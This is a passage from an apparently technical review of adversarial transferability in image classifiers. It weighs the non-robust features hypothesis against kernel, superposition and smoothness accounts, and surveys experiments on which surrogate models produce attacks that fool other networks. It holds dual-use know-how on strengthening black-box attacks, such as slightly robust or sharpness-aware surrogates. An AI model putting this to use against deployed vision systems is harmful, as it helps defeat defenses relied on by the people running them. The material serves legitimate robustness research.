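The table includes a direct test of whether separately trained networks rely on the same features. The standard network classified 58.3% of the images that carried the features of another standard network. This is far above the 10% expected by chance, so the two networks had a good deal in common, but far below the 94.1% it scored on ordinary photographs. The adversarially trained network scored 9.9% on the same images, as if they contained nothing it could use. The standard network scored 79.9% on images that carried the features of a slightly robust network.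 Springer and colleagues conclude that robust features are more universal, meaning that more models learn them. Part of the gap may instead arise because a robust network's features require larger changes to the starting image, which makes them stand out more against its original content.

### Same and different mistakes

Another way to measure overlap is to check whether two models make the same error on an adversarial example. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2023) separates three outcomes when an attack computed on one model is applied to another. The second model may predict the same wrong class as the first (a same mistake), predict another wrong class (a different mistake), or stay correct. With ten classes, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would make the same mistake one time in nine.

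Waseda and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs that also has ten classes. They found that most of the errors were same mistakes, with a non-trivial share of different ones. Both fit a partial overlap of features. Suppose that a dog photograph gives these scores, and that the attacker wants "cat":

| Model | Dog | Cat | Horse | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
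| Surrogate, original image | 5 | 3 | 2 | Dog |
| Surrogate, perturbed image | 2 | 5 | 2 | Cat |
| Target model, original image | 5 | 2 | 3 | Dog |
| Target model, perturbed image | 2 | 2 | 3 | Horse |

The perturbation weakens a fragile dog pattern that both models have learned, lowering each model's "dog" score by 3 points. It also adds a fragile cat pattern that only the surrogate has learned, raising the surrogate's "cat" score by 2 points. The target model therefore predicts its next-best class, "horse". If it had also learned the cat pattern, "cat" would score 4 against 3 for "horse", and it would predict "cat", as the surrogate does.

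Two models can make different mistakes even when they rely on exactly the same features. For example, a fine brown texture is evidence for both cats and horses, but one model may associate it mainly with cats and the other mainly with horses. An attack that adds the texture then moves the models towards different classes.

Two models making the same mistake does not prove that they share features. A dog looks more like a cat than like a truck, so a model that can no longer recognise a dog is likely to classify it as a cat, whatever pattern the attack removed. This effect should be weaker when the attacker picks the intended class at random. When Inkawhich and colleagues did this on ImageNet, about 97% or more of the target models' errors under PGD were to a class other than the intended one. Their other attack, which made the image resemble the intended class in the surrogate's internal features,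 produced that class far more often. The target models and the surrogate had therefore learned some of the same patterns for those classes, which plain PGD had mostly failed to use.

### Similarity between robust models

Jones and colleagues found that ImageNet models of different architectures become more similar, as measured on inverted images, as they become more robust. They suggested that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG on CIFAR-10, each from two random starts. The ResNets were similar to one another under both standard and adversarial training, which adds to the suspicion that skip connections affected Ilyas and colleagues' comparison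 of five architectures. After adversarial training, even ResNets and VGGs were highly similar.

Models with similar representations can still make different predictions. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared models trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. On inverted images from all the datasets, representations and predictions became more similar as the budget grew. On ordinary images, representations followed this trend clearly only on the full ImageNet, and the agreement between predictions fell.

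Robust models' lower accuracy gives them more chances to disagree, but it cannot fully explain their disagreement. Klabunde and colleagues removed the final layer of the most robust ImageNet models and trained a new one on the same representations for 30 passes through the data. The new models were less accurate and less robust than the originals, but they agreed with one another more often, except in pairs that included a poorly performing ResNet-18. The disagreement seems to arise largely in the final layer, which turns similar representations into different answers.

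Shared features may also not be enough for transfer. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, transfer depends on the target model using the features in a similar way, and two models with matching representations may still weight the features differently. CKA would not detect this difference. Among the most robust ImageNet models, Klabunde and colleagues even found that representations were more similar, by three of their four measures, on images where the models disagreed than on images where they agreed.

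### Similarity of input sensitivity

A measure closer to the attack compares how sensitive each model's loss is to individual pixels. It is usually the cosine between the two models' gradients, as in the formula of Demontis and colleagues. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first replaces the gradient at each pixel value with 0 if it is tiny, and otherwise with its sign, +1 or −1. It then takes the cosine between the two models' resulting maps and averages it over 100 images.

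If two maps each have 1,000 non-zero entries and share 600 locations, with the same sign at 450 and opposite signs at 150, their cosine is (450 − 150)/1,000 = 0.3. Two models that are sensitive in the same places but with unrelated signs have a cosine of about zero. A positive value therefore means that the same changes to the same pixels raise the loss of both models.

They compared four architectures on ImageNet photographs: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network) and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. They used a standard and an adversarially trained (robust) version of each. Similarity was near zero between standard models and between standard and robust models, but consistently positive between robust models, even across architectures.

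Transfer followed the same pattern. The tests used only images that every model had classified correctly. PGD examples made on the standard ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 fooled that network every time, but they fooled the standard ConvNeXt-B 3.4% of the time, ViT-B 1.4% and Swin-B 3.6%. Transfer rates among the robust models ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%, but robust models also resist direct attacks, which succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images. Dividing each transfer rate by the rate for a direct attack on the same target gives 10% to 32%.

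Those quotients may overstate the alignment somewhat. The images on which a small perturbation fools a robust model are probably ones it barely classified correctly, and other models may find the same images hard. A perturbation could then succeed on several models without any shared sensitivity. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control. The highest quotient, 32%, comes from an attack computed on Swin-B and tested on ViT-B. The robust versions of both models come from the same work on adversarial training for transformers, so they may be less independent than the others.

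Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found shared sensitivity in two other kinds of defended system. In a visual question-answering system, attacks made against the standard image encoder CLIP succeeded on at most 0.6% of questions when the system used a different encoder. Attacks transferred between three robust encoders succeeded on 6.0% to 11.8% of questions, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. But the robust encoders are all adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they started from the same weights. The other systems filtered or regenerated each image before classifying it, and all of them used the same classifier. Neither result is strong evidence about models trained separately from the start.

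### What a similarity near zero means

A similarity near zero between standard models seems to contradict the premise that they learn similar non-robust features, but it could also reflect a weakness of the measure. The map depends on the gradient at a single point, the clean image, and in a standard network much of that gradient may be specific to the network. Suppose two models use exactly the same 200 weak coordinates, but each also gives weight to irrelevant coordinates of its own, and these extra weights have three times the norm of the useful ones. The cosine between their gradients is then 1/(1 + 3²) = 0.1, even though their useful features are the same. With ten times the norm, it is about 0.01.

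Even a small cosine between two models' gradients can matter. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, two unrelated gradients typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, so a value of 0.02 would be much larger than chance would explain. A fiftieth of the attack's effect would then carry over to the target model, which is enough to fool it if it can be fooled with a fiftieth of the perturbation budget.

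The same experiments provide the best evidence that the measure misses something. Besides PGD, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran OPS, an attack designed to transfer, which computes gradients on transformed versions of the input. With the same standard ResNet-50 as the source model and the same budget of 4/255, OPS fooled ConvNeXt-B on 21.8% of images, ViT-B on 8.2% and Swin-B on 13.0%.

General damage to the image doesn't explain these errors, because it would not produce a particular class. When OPS targeted a class with a budget of 16/255, the three target models output that class on 20.2%, 10.6% and 4.4% of images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. PGD scored 0.0% on all three. A convolutional network from 2015 and two transformers therefore respond to some of the same class patterns, and plain PGD misses them because it follows the part of the gradient specific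 to the surrogate. This explanation fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that random shifts and rotations undo the least transferable attacks.

The measure is only part of the explanation, though. PGD is the standard attack to which the hypothesis applies, and it barely transferred between these architectures. Tramèr and colleagues measured close decision boundaries, but in small models trained on digits. For large networks with different architectures, the premise that models learn similar non-robust features looks too strong as stated.

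The example with weak coordinates suggests a weaker version that fits most of these results. Suppose each model picks 200 weak coordinates at random. If the data contain 400, two models share 100 on average, and an L-infinity perturbation of 0.2 computed against one reduces the other's accuracy to 50%. If the data contain 20,000 equally good ones, two models share only 2 on average, and the accuracy drops from 92.1% to 91.7%. Every model still relies on useful non-robust features, but there is almost no transfer. A robust model has far fewer usable features. In this example only the strong coordinate survives the attack, so all robust models must use it.

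How similar standard models are would then depend on how many interchangeable fragile patterns the data contain and on what makes a network learn some of them rather than others. Architecture, training method and the frequency of each pattern all make some patterns more likely to be learned. This would explain why two ResNets share more than a ResNet and a transformer, and why adversarial training makes models more alike. The hypothesis, as Ilyas and colleagues stated it, does not address why networks learn some patterns rather than others, but two other accounts of transfer do.

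### Features fixed by a kernel

One of them comes from the theory of very wide networks. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe take their features from the network's tangent kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view. When the hidden layers are wide enough, training hardly changes this function, and the architecture alone determines it. A network trained until it fits its labels y exactly, starting from outputs near zero, then computes

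$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{v_i^{\top} y}{\lambda_i}\; v_i^{\top} k(x)$$

Here $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and every training image, and $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix of similarities between the training images. Each product $v_i^{\top} k(x)$ is a feature. The training images and the architecture fix all the features before training starts, and the labels only set their weights.

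For a linear model, these features are the singular directions that Goh used. Dividing by λ gives a large weight to directions along which the images vary little, if the labels have any component there. These large weights make the model fragile in the same way as the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues.

On this account, two wide networks with the same architecture and training images compute the same function, whatever their starting weights, so every adversarial example for one also fools the other. Different architectures have different kernels, and transfer between them depends on how similar the kernels are.

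This conflicts with the hypothesis on one point. The formula does not require correct labels, so two wide networks trained on the same images with the same random labels would still compute the same function and share all their adversarial examples. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect transfer here, because it attributes transfer to patterns that predict labels on new images, and no pattern in the data predicts random ones. Testing this would take little compute. Kumano and colleagues came close with random noise and random labels, but they tested whether a new network could learn from the perturbations, not whether the perturbations transferred.

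Networks of ordinary width don't behave as the formula predicts. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* found that surrogates differing only in their starting weights mostly produce transferable examples from different images. If starting weights made no difference, the images would be the same. Real networks develop new features as they train, and these features differ between runs.

### Features that share dimensions

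The superposition account attributes agreement between models to how each network stores its concepts. Suppose a network represents five concepts in two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts them at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Activating one concept by one unit then also raises its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 each and lowers the other two by 0.81 each. An attacker can therefore raise concept A by activating its neighbour B, even if the two concepts are unrelated.

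Five concepts can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 ways, not counting rotations and reflections. If a second network's arrangement were random, A and B would be neighbours only half the time. Otherwise, the same attack would lower A by 0.81 for each unit of B. Interference alone would therefore make transfer unreliable. Transfer becomes reliable when correlations in the data lead both networks to the same arrangement, as in the synthetic experiments of Stevinson and colleagues.

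The three accounts make different predictions about some experiments:

| Experiment | Non-robust features | Fixed kernel | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make both networks much wider | Little change in transfer | More transfer, since starting weights matter less | Less vulnerability, since concepts no longer need to share dimensions |
| Train both on the same images with the same random labels | No reason for transfer | Full transfer between networks of the same architecture | Transfer only if the arrangements match |
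| Train a new network on perturbations that transfer | It classifies clean images above chance | It copies the first network, right or wrong | It may learn nothing useful about clean images |

Superposition and the non-robust features hypothesis predict most clearly different results in the relabelling experiment. Suppose an attack raises the surrogate's "frog" score by activating an unrelated concept, such as a striped texture. A new network trained on those images with the label "frog" would learn that stripes mean frogs and do badly on real frogs, even though the attack had fooled every network that arranges its features the same way. The good clean accuracy of networks trained on shifted labels shows that ordinary PGD perturbations contain more than this kind of interference, but interference could still account for a large part of their success on other models.

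Researchers could narrow this down by training one new network on the adversarial examples that transfer and another on those that do not, then comparing their accuracy on clean images. This would also test the score of Crawford and colleagues. The hypothesis predicts that the first network will be much more accurate. If transfer comes mostly from a shared arrangement of concepts, its advantage should be small.

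## What the hypothesis predicts about good surrogates

An attacker who cannot see the target model has to choose a surrogate, and the hypothesis implies which surrogates should work. If adversarial examples transfer because models share non-robust features, a good surrogate relies on the features that most target models use, and an attack on it changes those features more than ones peculiar to the surrogate.

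### Broad and narrow surrogates

A surrogate can gain from using many features. Under an L-infinity budget, adversarial examples from a surrogate that averages all 400 weak coordinates transfer better than those from one that averages only 200, because they perturb every coordinate that any target uses.

The size of this advantage depends on the norm. An L-infinity attacker can move every coordinate by the full budget, so the broad surrogate loses nothing by also moving the 200 coordinates that the target ignores. An L2 attacker has to divide a fixed length. With budget ε, the broad surrogate moves each of 400 coordinates by ε/√400, while the narrow one moves each of 200 by ε/√200. The table gives the target model's accuracy under attack, compared with 92.1% on clean data for a model that averages 200 coordinates and 97.7% for one that averages all 400. (An L2 budget of 4 is the length of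 a perturbation that moves all 400 coordinates by 0.2.)

| Surrogate | Target model | L-infinity 0.2 | L2 2 | L2 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 coordinates | 200 coordinates | 7.9% | 50.0% | 7.9% |
| 200 coordinates | Another 200, with 100 in common | 50.0% | 66.1% | 27.9% |
| 200 coordinates | All 400 coordinates | 50.0% | 72.1% | 20.4% |

The broad surrogate still does better against a narrow target under L2, but its advantage is smaller. The cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.71 whichever is the surrogate, so a transferred attack has the same share of a direct attack's effect in both directions. The broad model keeps more of its accuracy under attack only because it has more to begin with.

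More generally, suppose the data contain N equally good coordinates, the surrogate uses m of them and the target uses n, all chosen at random. An L-infinity attack then moves a fraction m/N of the target's coordinates on average, while the expected cosine is √(mn)/N. Doubling m doubles the effect on the target under L-infinity but raises it by only 41% under L2.

### Quirks and adversarial training

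In the coordinate example, quirks don't weaken an L-infinity attack, because each quirk can have its own coordinate. In an image, each pixel belongs to many patterns at once, so a quirk and a shared pattern can push the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose a shared pattern pulls every pixel with strength 1, and the surrogate's quirks add a random, normally distributed pull with zero mean and a standard deviation of 3. A sign step then moves 63% of the pixels in the shared pattern's direction and 37% against it, so the attack keeps 26% of the effect it would have without quirks. With a standard deviation of 1, it keeps 68%.

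Adversarial training should shrink quirks, but it also shrinks the fragile features that standard target models use. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the two effects combine. In that model, adversarial training raises the learned variance in every direction and so lowers the classifier's weight on it, by the largest factor where the data vary least. Suppose the gradient of every standard network has three parts:

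- quirks of its own, with variance 0.01 and size 3
- a shared fragile pattern, with variance 1 and size 1
- a shared robust pattern, with variance 100 and size 0.3

The table gives the cosine between the gradients of a surrogate and a target. Slight training here means 1/λ = 0.1 in the formula for the learned variance, and strong training means 1/λ = 10.

| Surrogate's training | Standard target | Standard target, no quirks in either network | Strongly trained target |
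|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Slight adversarial | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Strong adversarial | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The column without quirks shows the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which attacks transfer between standard models because the models learn the same fragile features. In this version, adversarial training can only make a surrogate worse for attacking standard models. With quirks, slight adversarial training nearly triples the surrogate's cosine with a standard target, but strong training removes about two thirds of that gain. This result assumes that quirks are more fragile than shared features, which is not part of the hypothesis. For a robust target, the cosine rises with the surrogate's robustness, whether or not quirks are included.

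Ilyas and colleagues proved the formula only for small budgets, so the figures for strong training are only illustrative. The cosine also leaves out the size of the target's gradient, which is small in a robust model.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested how a surrogate's robustness affects transfer. They used ten ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with L2 training budgets from 0 to 5. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each color value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

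The experiment used 1,000 test images, one from each class, each assigned a random intended class. The attack took 300 sign-gradient steps within an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and directly raised the intended class's score. It also used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing, all of which help transfer. The table shows how often target models output the intended class. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time.

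| Surrogate's training budget | Average of eight convolutional networks | ResNet-50 v2 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 15.3% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 59.5% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Success against every convolutional network peaked at a budget of about 0.1, while success against the transformers peaked at larger budgets. The gain for CLIP is notable because CLIP learned to match images with captions and never trained on ImageNet labels.

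The peak depends on the attack's loss as well as on the surrogate. When Springer and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss in the attack, the surrogate trained at 1 fooled six of the eight convolutional networks more often than the one trained at 0.1.

To find out why slight robustness helps, they perturbed images to imitate a chosen photograph in the surrogate's last hidden layer. They measured the cosine between the target model's representations of the perturbed image and of that photograph. For ResNet-50 v2, the cosine rose from 0.28 with the standard surrogate to 0.50 at a training budget of 0.1, and fell back to 0.32 at 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21 and fell back to 0.09. The pattern was the same but weaker on CIFAR-10, where the cosine for VGG-16, for example, rose from 0.74 to 0.75 at a budget of 0.05 and fell to 0.64 at 1.

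Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while no standard network's features overlap substantially with those of all the others. They suggest that attacks on a standard surrogate often rely on a few highly vulnerable features that other networks may lack. A surrogate trained against larger perturbations starts to ignore fragile features that standard networks still use, so attacks on it no longer change those features. This explanation fits their earlier idea that many fragile features are small parts of visible objects.

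Every surrogate was a ResNet-50, so the evidence is narrower than the claim. The representation test also measures how far a perturbation's effect carries over to another network, so it is more like a more detailed measurement of transfer than an independent explanation.

The result contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, which gives no reason for a surrogate to improve when training removes some of its fragile features. But it doesn't show that these attacks work by moving robust features. A perturbation that uses the whole L-infinity budget of 16/255 on a 224 by 224 image has an L2 norm of about 24, more than 240 times the training budget of 0.1. A feature that survives the training perturbations can therefore still be non-robust at the attack's budget.

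Springer and colleagues also attacked target models adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. Examples from standard surrogates did not transfer to these models, but transfer success rose substantially with the surrogate's robustness, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute the same peak to the smoothness of the surrogate's loss and the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, without referring to features. They count a model as smoother when the largest curvature of its loss around an image is lower. On a smooth loss, the gradient changes slowly from point to point, so an attack's later steps keep to the same direction.

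Adversarial training makes the loss smoother. If a training image sits at a minimum of the loss and the largest curvature there is σ, the worst L2 perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2$$

Adversarial training penalizes this rise more heavily as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that curvature fell quickly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while cosine similarity with target models fell gradually across all budgets. The best surrogate therefore has a small training budget, which provides most of the available smoothness with little loss of similarity.

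They also proved a lower bound on the transfer rate, which rises with the surrogate's smoothness and with gradient similarity. The bound uses the worst case over the dataset for both quantities, so it indicates which properties matter rather than how often an attack will succeed. Regressions over many surrogates gave evidence that both properties matter in practice. Gradient similarity correlated with attack success at 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the dataset, target model and budget, and smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. The two together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. The surrogate's clean accuracy was nearly useless for predicting success, with correlations between −0.26 and 0.29.

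On CIFAR-10, smoothness mattered more and similarity less as the attack budget grew. This is plausible because a larger perturbation depends more on how the gradient changes away from the original image.

The table below combines two of their measurements for ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 against a standard VGG-16. The methods in the middle rows penalize the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (input-gradient penalty) or the gradients of the class scores (Jacobian penalty). Sharpness-aware minimization keeps the loss low under small changes to the weights.

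| Surrogate's training | Gradient cosine with VGG-16 | Errors caused at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 0.196 | 64.3% |
| Sharpness-aware and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% |

The input-gradient penalty raised success by 13 points without changing the cosine, so similarity at the clean image can't be the whole explanation.

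This account only partly competes with the hypothesis. Shared features could produce the overlap that gradient similarity measures, and smoothness may matter because it makes the attack depend less on the surrogate's quirks. The results on sharpness-aware training support the prediction about quirks. Crawford and colleagues found that this training mainly removes attacks that work on only one network and leaves the fragile features unchanged. Attacks from a surrogate with the same features and fewer quirks should transfer better, and they did on both datasets.

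The accounts differ on why similarity falls at large training budgets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the training data, because adversarial examples lie outside the region of natural images. As evidence, they show that common ways of altering training data have the same effect. CutMix, for example, pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels accordingly. At its strongest setting, it cut the surrogate's success rate on ResNet-50 at 4/255 from 54.3% to 13.5%.

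However, a difference between the surrogate's and the target's training data cannot fully explain the loss of similarity. Label smoothing trains a network to give a little probability to every wrong class. Two networks trained this way had a cosine similarity of only 0.022, compared with 0.141 for two standard networks, even though both networks in each pair had trained on the same kind of data. These training methods may instead change which patterns a network learns or make its gradients noisier.

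### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each layer's activations using their mean and variance over the current batch of images, which makes deep networks easier to train. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that it shifts networks towards non-robust features. The table gives results for ImageNet networks with and without batch normalization. The last column shows how often an iterated sign attack on each network fooled five other architectures.

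| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 0.25 | Average success on other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with batch normalization | 76.5% | 19.5% | 69.1% |
| ResNet-50, without | 71.6% | 28.0% | 88.7% |
| VGG-19, with batch normalization | 74.2% | 6.9% | 41.6% |
| VGG-19, without | 72.4% | 16.5% | 57.8% |

Networks with batch normalization were more accurate and more fragile but worse surrogates. Benz and colleagues infer that robust features transfer better than non-robust ones.

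Relabelled images provide more direct evidence about which features the networks learn. A ResNet-18 without batch normalization learned nothing from the random-label set, staying at 10% accuracy, while the same architecture with batch normalization began to learn after about 25 passes through the data. Benz and colleagues also built a set in which the robust features indicate one class and the non-robust features another. The network with batch normalization followed the robust features at first, reaching about 80% accuracy on their labels, and then largely switched to the non-robust ones. The network without it followed the robust features throughout.

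The failure on the random-label set may be partly due to the difficulty of fitting such a set with a network that trains less easily. The networks without batch normalization are also far from robust. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 without it fell from 92.2% to 29.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, so it must still rely on some fragile patterns.

The result seems to count against the hypothesis. If shared non-robust features cause transfer, a network that relies on them more should be a better surrogate, yet it was a worse one. Batch normalization may add fragile features that other networks don't share, or it may add quirks, and either could reconcile the result with the hypothesis. Benz and colleagues' measure of feature robustness doesn't favor either explanation. It is the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient after a little random noise is added,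 so it is close to a measure of smoothness. Networks without batch normalization score higher on it, and Zhang and colleagues' account predicts the same improvement in transfer from that fact alone.

Early stopping raises a similar problem. Benz and colleagues found that a surrogate's attacks transfer best early in training and then gradually transfer less well. They attribute this to networks learning robust features before non-robust ones. *Going Further* (2023) tested this explanation by training surrogates on a robust set and on a non-robust set. Transfer from both followed nearly the same course as from a surrogate trained on ordinary images, peaking around epochs 50 and 100 and then declining. A surrogate trained only on non-robust features has no early stage of robust learning, so the explanation can't account for why early stopping improves transfer.

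### Adversarially trained surrogates in 2025

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared standard and adversarially trained surrogates across more ImageNet architectures. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, using a method that saves computation by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation. They used published weights for the standard versions.

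The transfer experiment used four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input and adds momentum. It ran on 2,000 test images with perturbations limited to 16/255, and any misclassification counted as a success. Each average below covers 32 surrogate-target pairs.

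| Surrogate | Target model | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Awad and colleagues emphasize the 13.2% accuracy of robust models under attack from other robust models. That figure is low partly because the targets have lower clean accuracy, and robust surrogates reduced accuracy by almost the same number of percentage points on standard and robust targets. The largest effect is that robust targets resist attacks from standard surrogates but not from robust ones. The hypothesis predicts this, because a robust target does not use most of the patterns that an attack on a standard surrogate changes.

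For standard targets, the adversarially trained surrogate did better in 27 of 32 pairs. Three of the five exceptions were attacks between networks of the same family: DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. In the EfficientNet case, the standard surrogate cut the target's accuracy to 14.4% and the robust one only to 22.9%. This fits the hypothesis well, because networks from one family probably learn many of the same fragile features, and adversarial training removes some of them from the surrogate.

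Transformers followed the general pattern as targets. Attacks on the three convolutional surrogates left the standard ViT-Base with 44% to 60% accuracy when the surrogates had standard training, and 30% to 40% when they had adversarial training. The robust ViT-Tiny was a much weaker surrogate against robust convolutional networks than the robust convolutional surrogates, leaving accuracies of 15% to 28% compared with 5% to 13%. But it reduced the robust ViT-Base to 6.9%. ViT-Tiny was the only transformer surrogate, so we can't separate the effect of its architecture from that of its small size. Training may matter as well, since Zhang and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training vision transformers makes attacks transfer less well from them.

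To explain their results, Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels contributed most to a network's prediction. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Awad and colleagues argue that different models share such object-level patterns, so perturbations that disrupt these patterns transfer. The maps are illustrative examples, not measurements over many images. They also show what a network uses on a clean image, which may differ from what an attack changes.

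Another weakness of the comparison is that the adversarially trained convolutional networks had no extra data augmentation, while the published standard weights come from a variety of training recipes. Zhang and colleagues found that some augmentations greatly reduce a surrogate's transfer, so differences in recipe could account for part of the gap between standard and robust surrogates. Training the standard networks with the same recipe as the robust ones would rule this out.

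### Predictions made in advance

Two of the results follow from the 2019 hypothesis without further assumptions. Robust surrogates should attack robust targets better than standard surrogates do, and surrogates should do well against targets that learn similar features, such as models in the same family. Both predictions held in the experiments, although the researchers did not test them as predictions of the hypothesis.

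A third consequence is that strong adversarial training should make a surrogate worse against standard targets. The evidence is mixed. Transfer fell at large training budgets in experiments by Springer and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. But Benz and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 3 fooled the five other ImageNet architectures 97% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the standard network. They counted any error as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the target predict a chosen class. They also tested no small training budgets, so a slightly robust surrogate might have done better.

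A revised version of the hypothesis, not the original, predicted that slightly robust models make better surrogates. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* had proposed, based on a small experiment, that slightly robust features are the most widely shared, and the larger study then confirmed the prediction about surrogates. Zhang and colleagues also correctly predicted that combining sharpness-aware minimization with a gradient penalty would help, because the first improved similarity more and the second improved smoothness more. The combination generally produced better surrogates than either method alone.

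The feature-based explanation of batch normalization's effect on transfer came after the result. If batch normalization had improved transfer, the non-robust features it adds could have explained the improvement, since the hypothesis attributes transfer to such features. Because it made transfer worse, the explanation was instead that robust features transfer better. The result gives this account little support, because the account could have fit either outcome.

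The coordinate example suggests that a broad surrogate's advantage shrinks under L2. This prediction remains open because all of these transfer attacks used L-infinity budgets.

### Ranking surrogates with the shifted-label set

If an attack transfers because it moves useful features, an experimenter should be able to rank surrogates without attacking any target. They would build a shifted-label set with each surrogate, train a new network on each set, and prefer the surrogate whose set gives the highest accuracy on clean images. In the coordinate example, accuracy after training on a surrogate's set equals the error rate that its attack causes, so the ranking is exactly right. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the broad surrogate would score 92.1%, and a narrow surrogate that shares 100 coordinates with the target would score 50%.

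The evidence from real networks only weakly supports a ranking method, because it consists of one correct comparison between two very different surrogates. Ilyas and colleagues compared five architectures using only one surrogate. Their control experiment on CIFAR-10 compared two, and its accuracies rank a standard surrogate far above one trained with an L2 budget of 0.5. Springer and colleagues' representation test on CIFAR-10 gives the same order, with a cosine for VGG-16 of 0.74 at a training budget of 0 and 0.67 at 0.5.

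The harder test is whether the score would also favor a slightly robust surrogate over a standard one. The ResNet-50s that Springer and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with budgets from 0 to 1, would suit this test. If clean accuracy peaked at the same small budget as transfer, the extra transfer would come from perturbations that contain more features that a new network can use. If accuracy fell steadily while transfer rose and fell, smoothness would better explain the peak in transfer.

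The method also has practical limits. The perturbations would need the same budget as the transfer attack, because small perturbations seldom fool a robust surrogate and leave little in the images to learn. The learning network would need batch normalization, since a ResNet-18 without it stayed at 10% on the random-label set and would probably give every surrogate the same score. Replications of the shifted-label result on CIFAR-10 differ by ten points, so the score could distinguish only surrogates whose results differ by more than that, unless the experimenter averaged many training runs. The gradient cosine, which correlated with transfer success at up to 0.92, needs no new training, but the attacker has to compute it against a stand-in for the target model.
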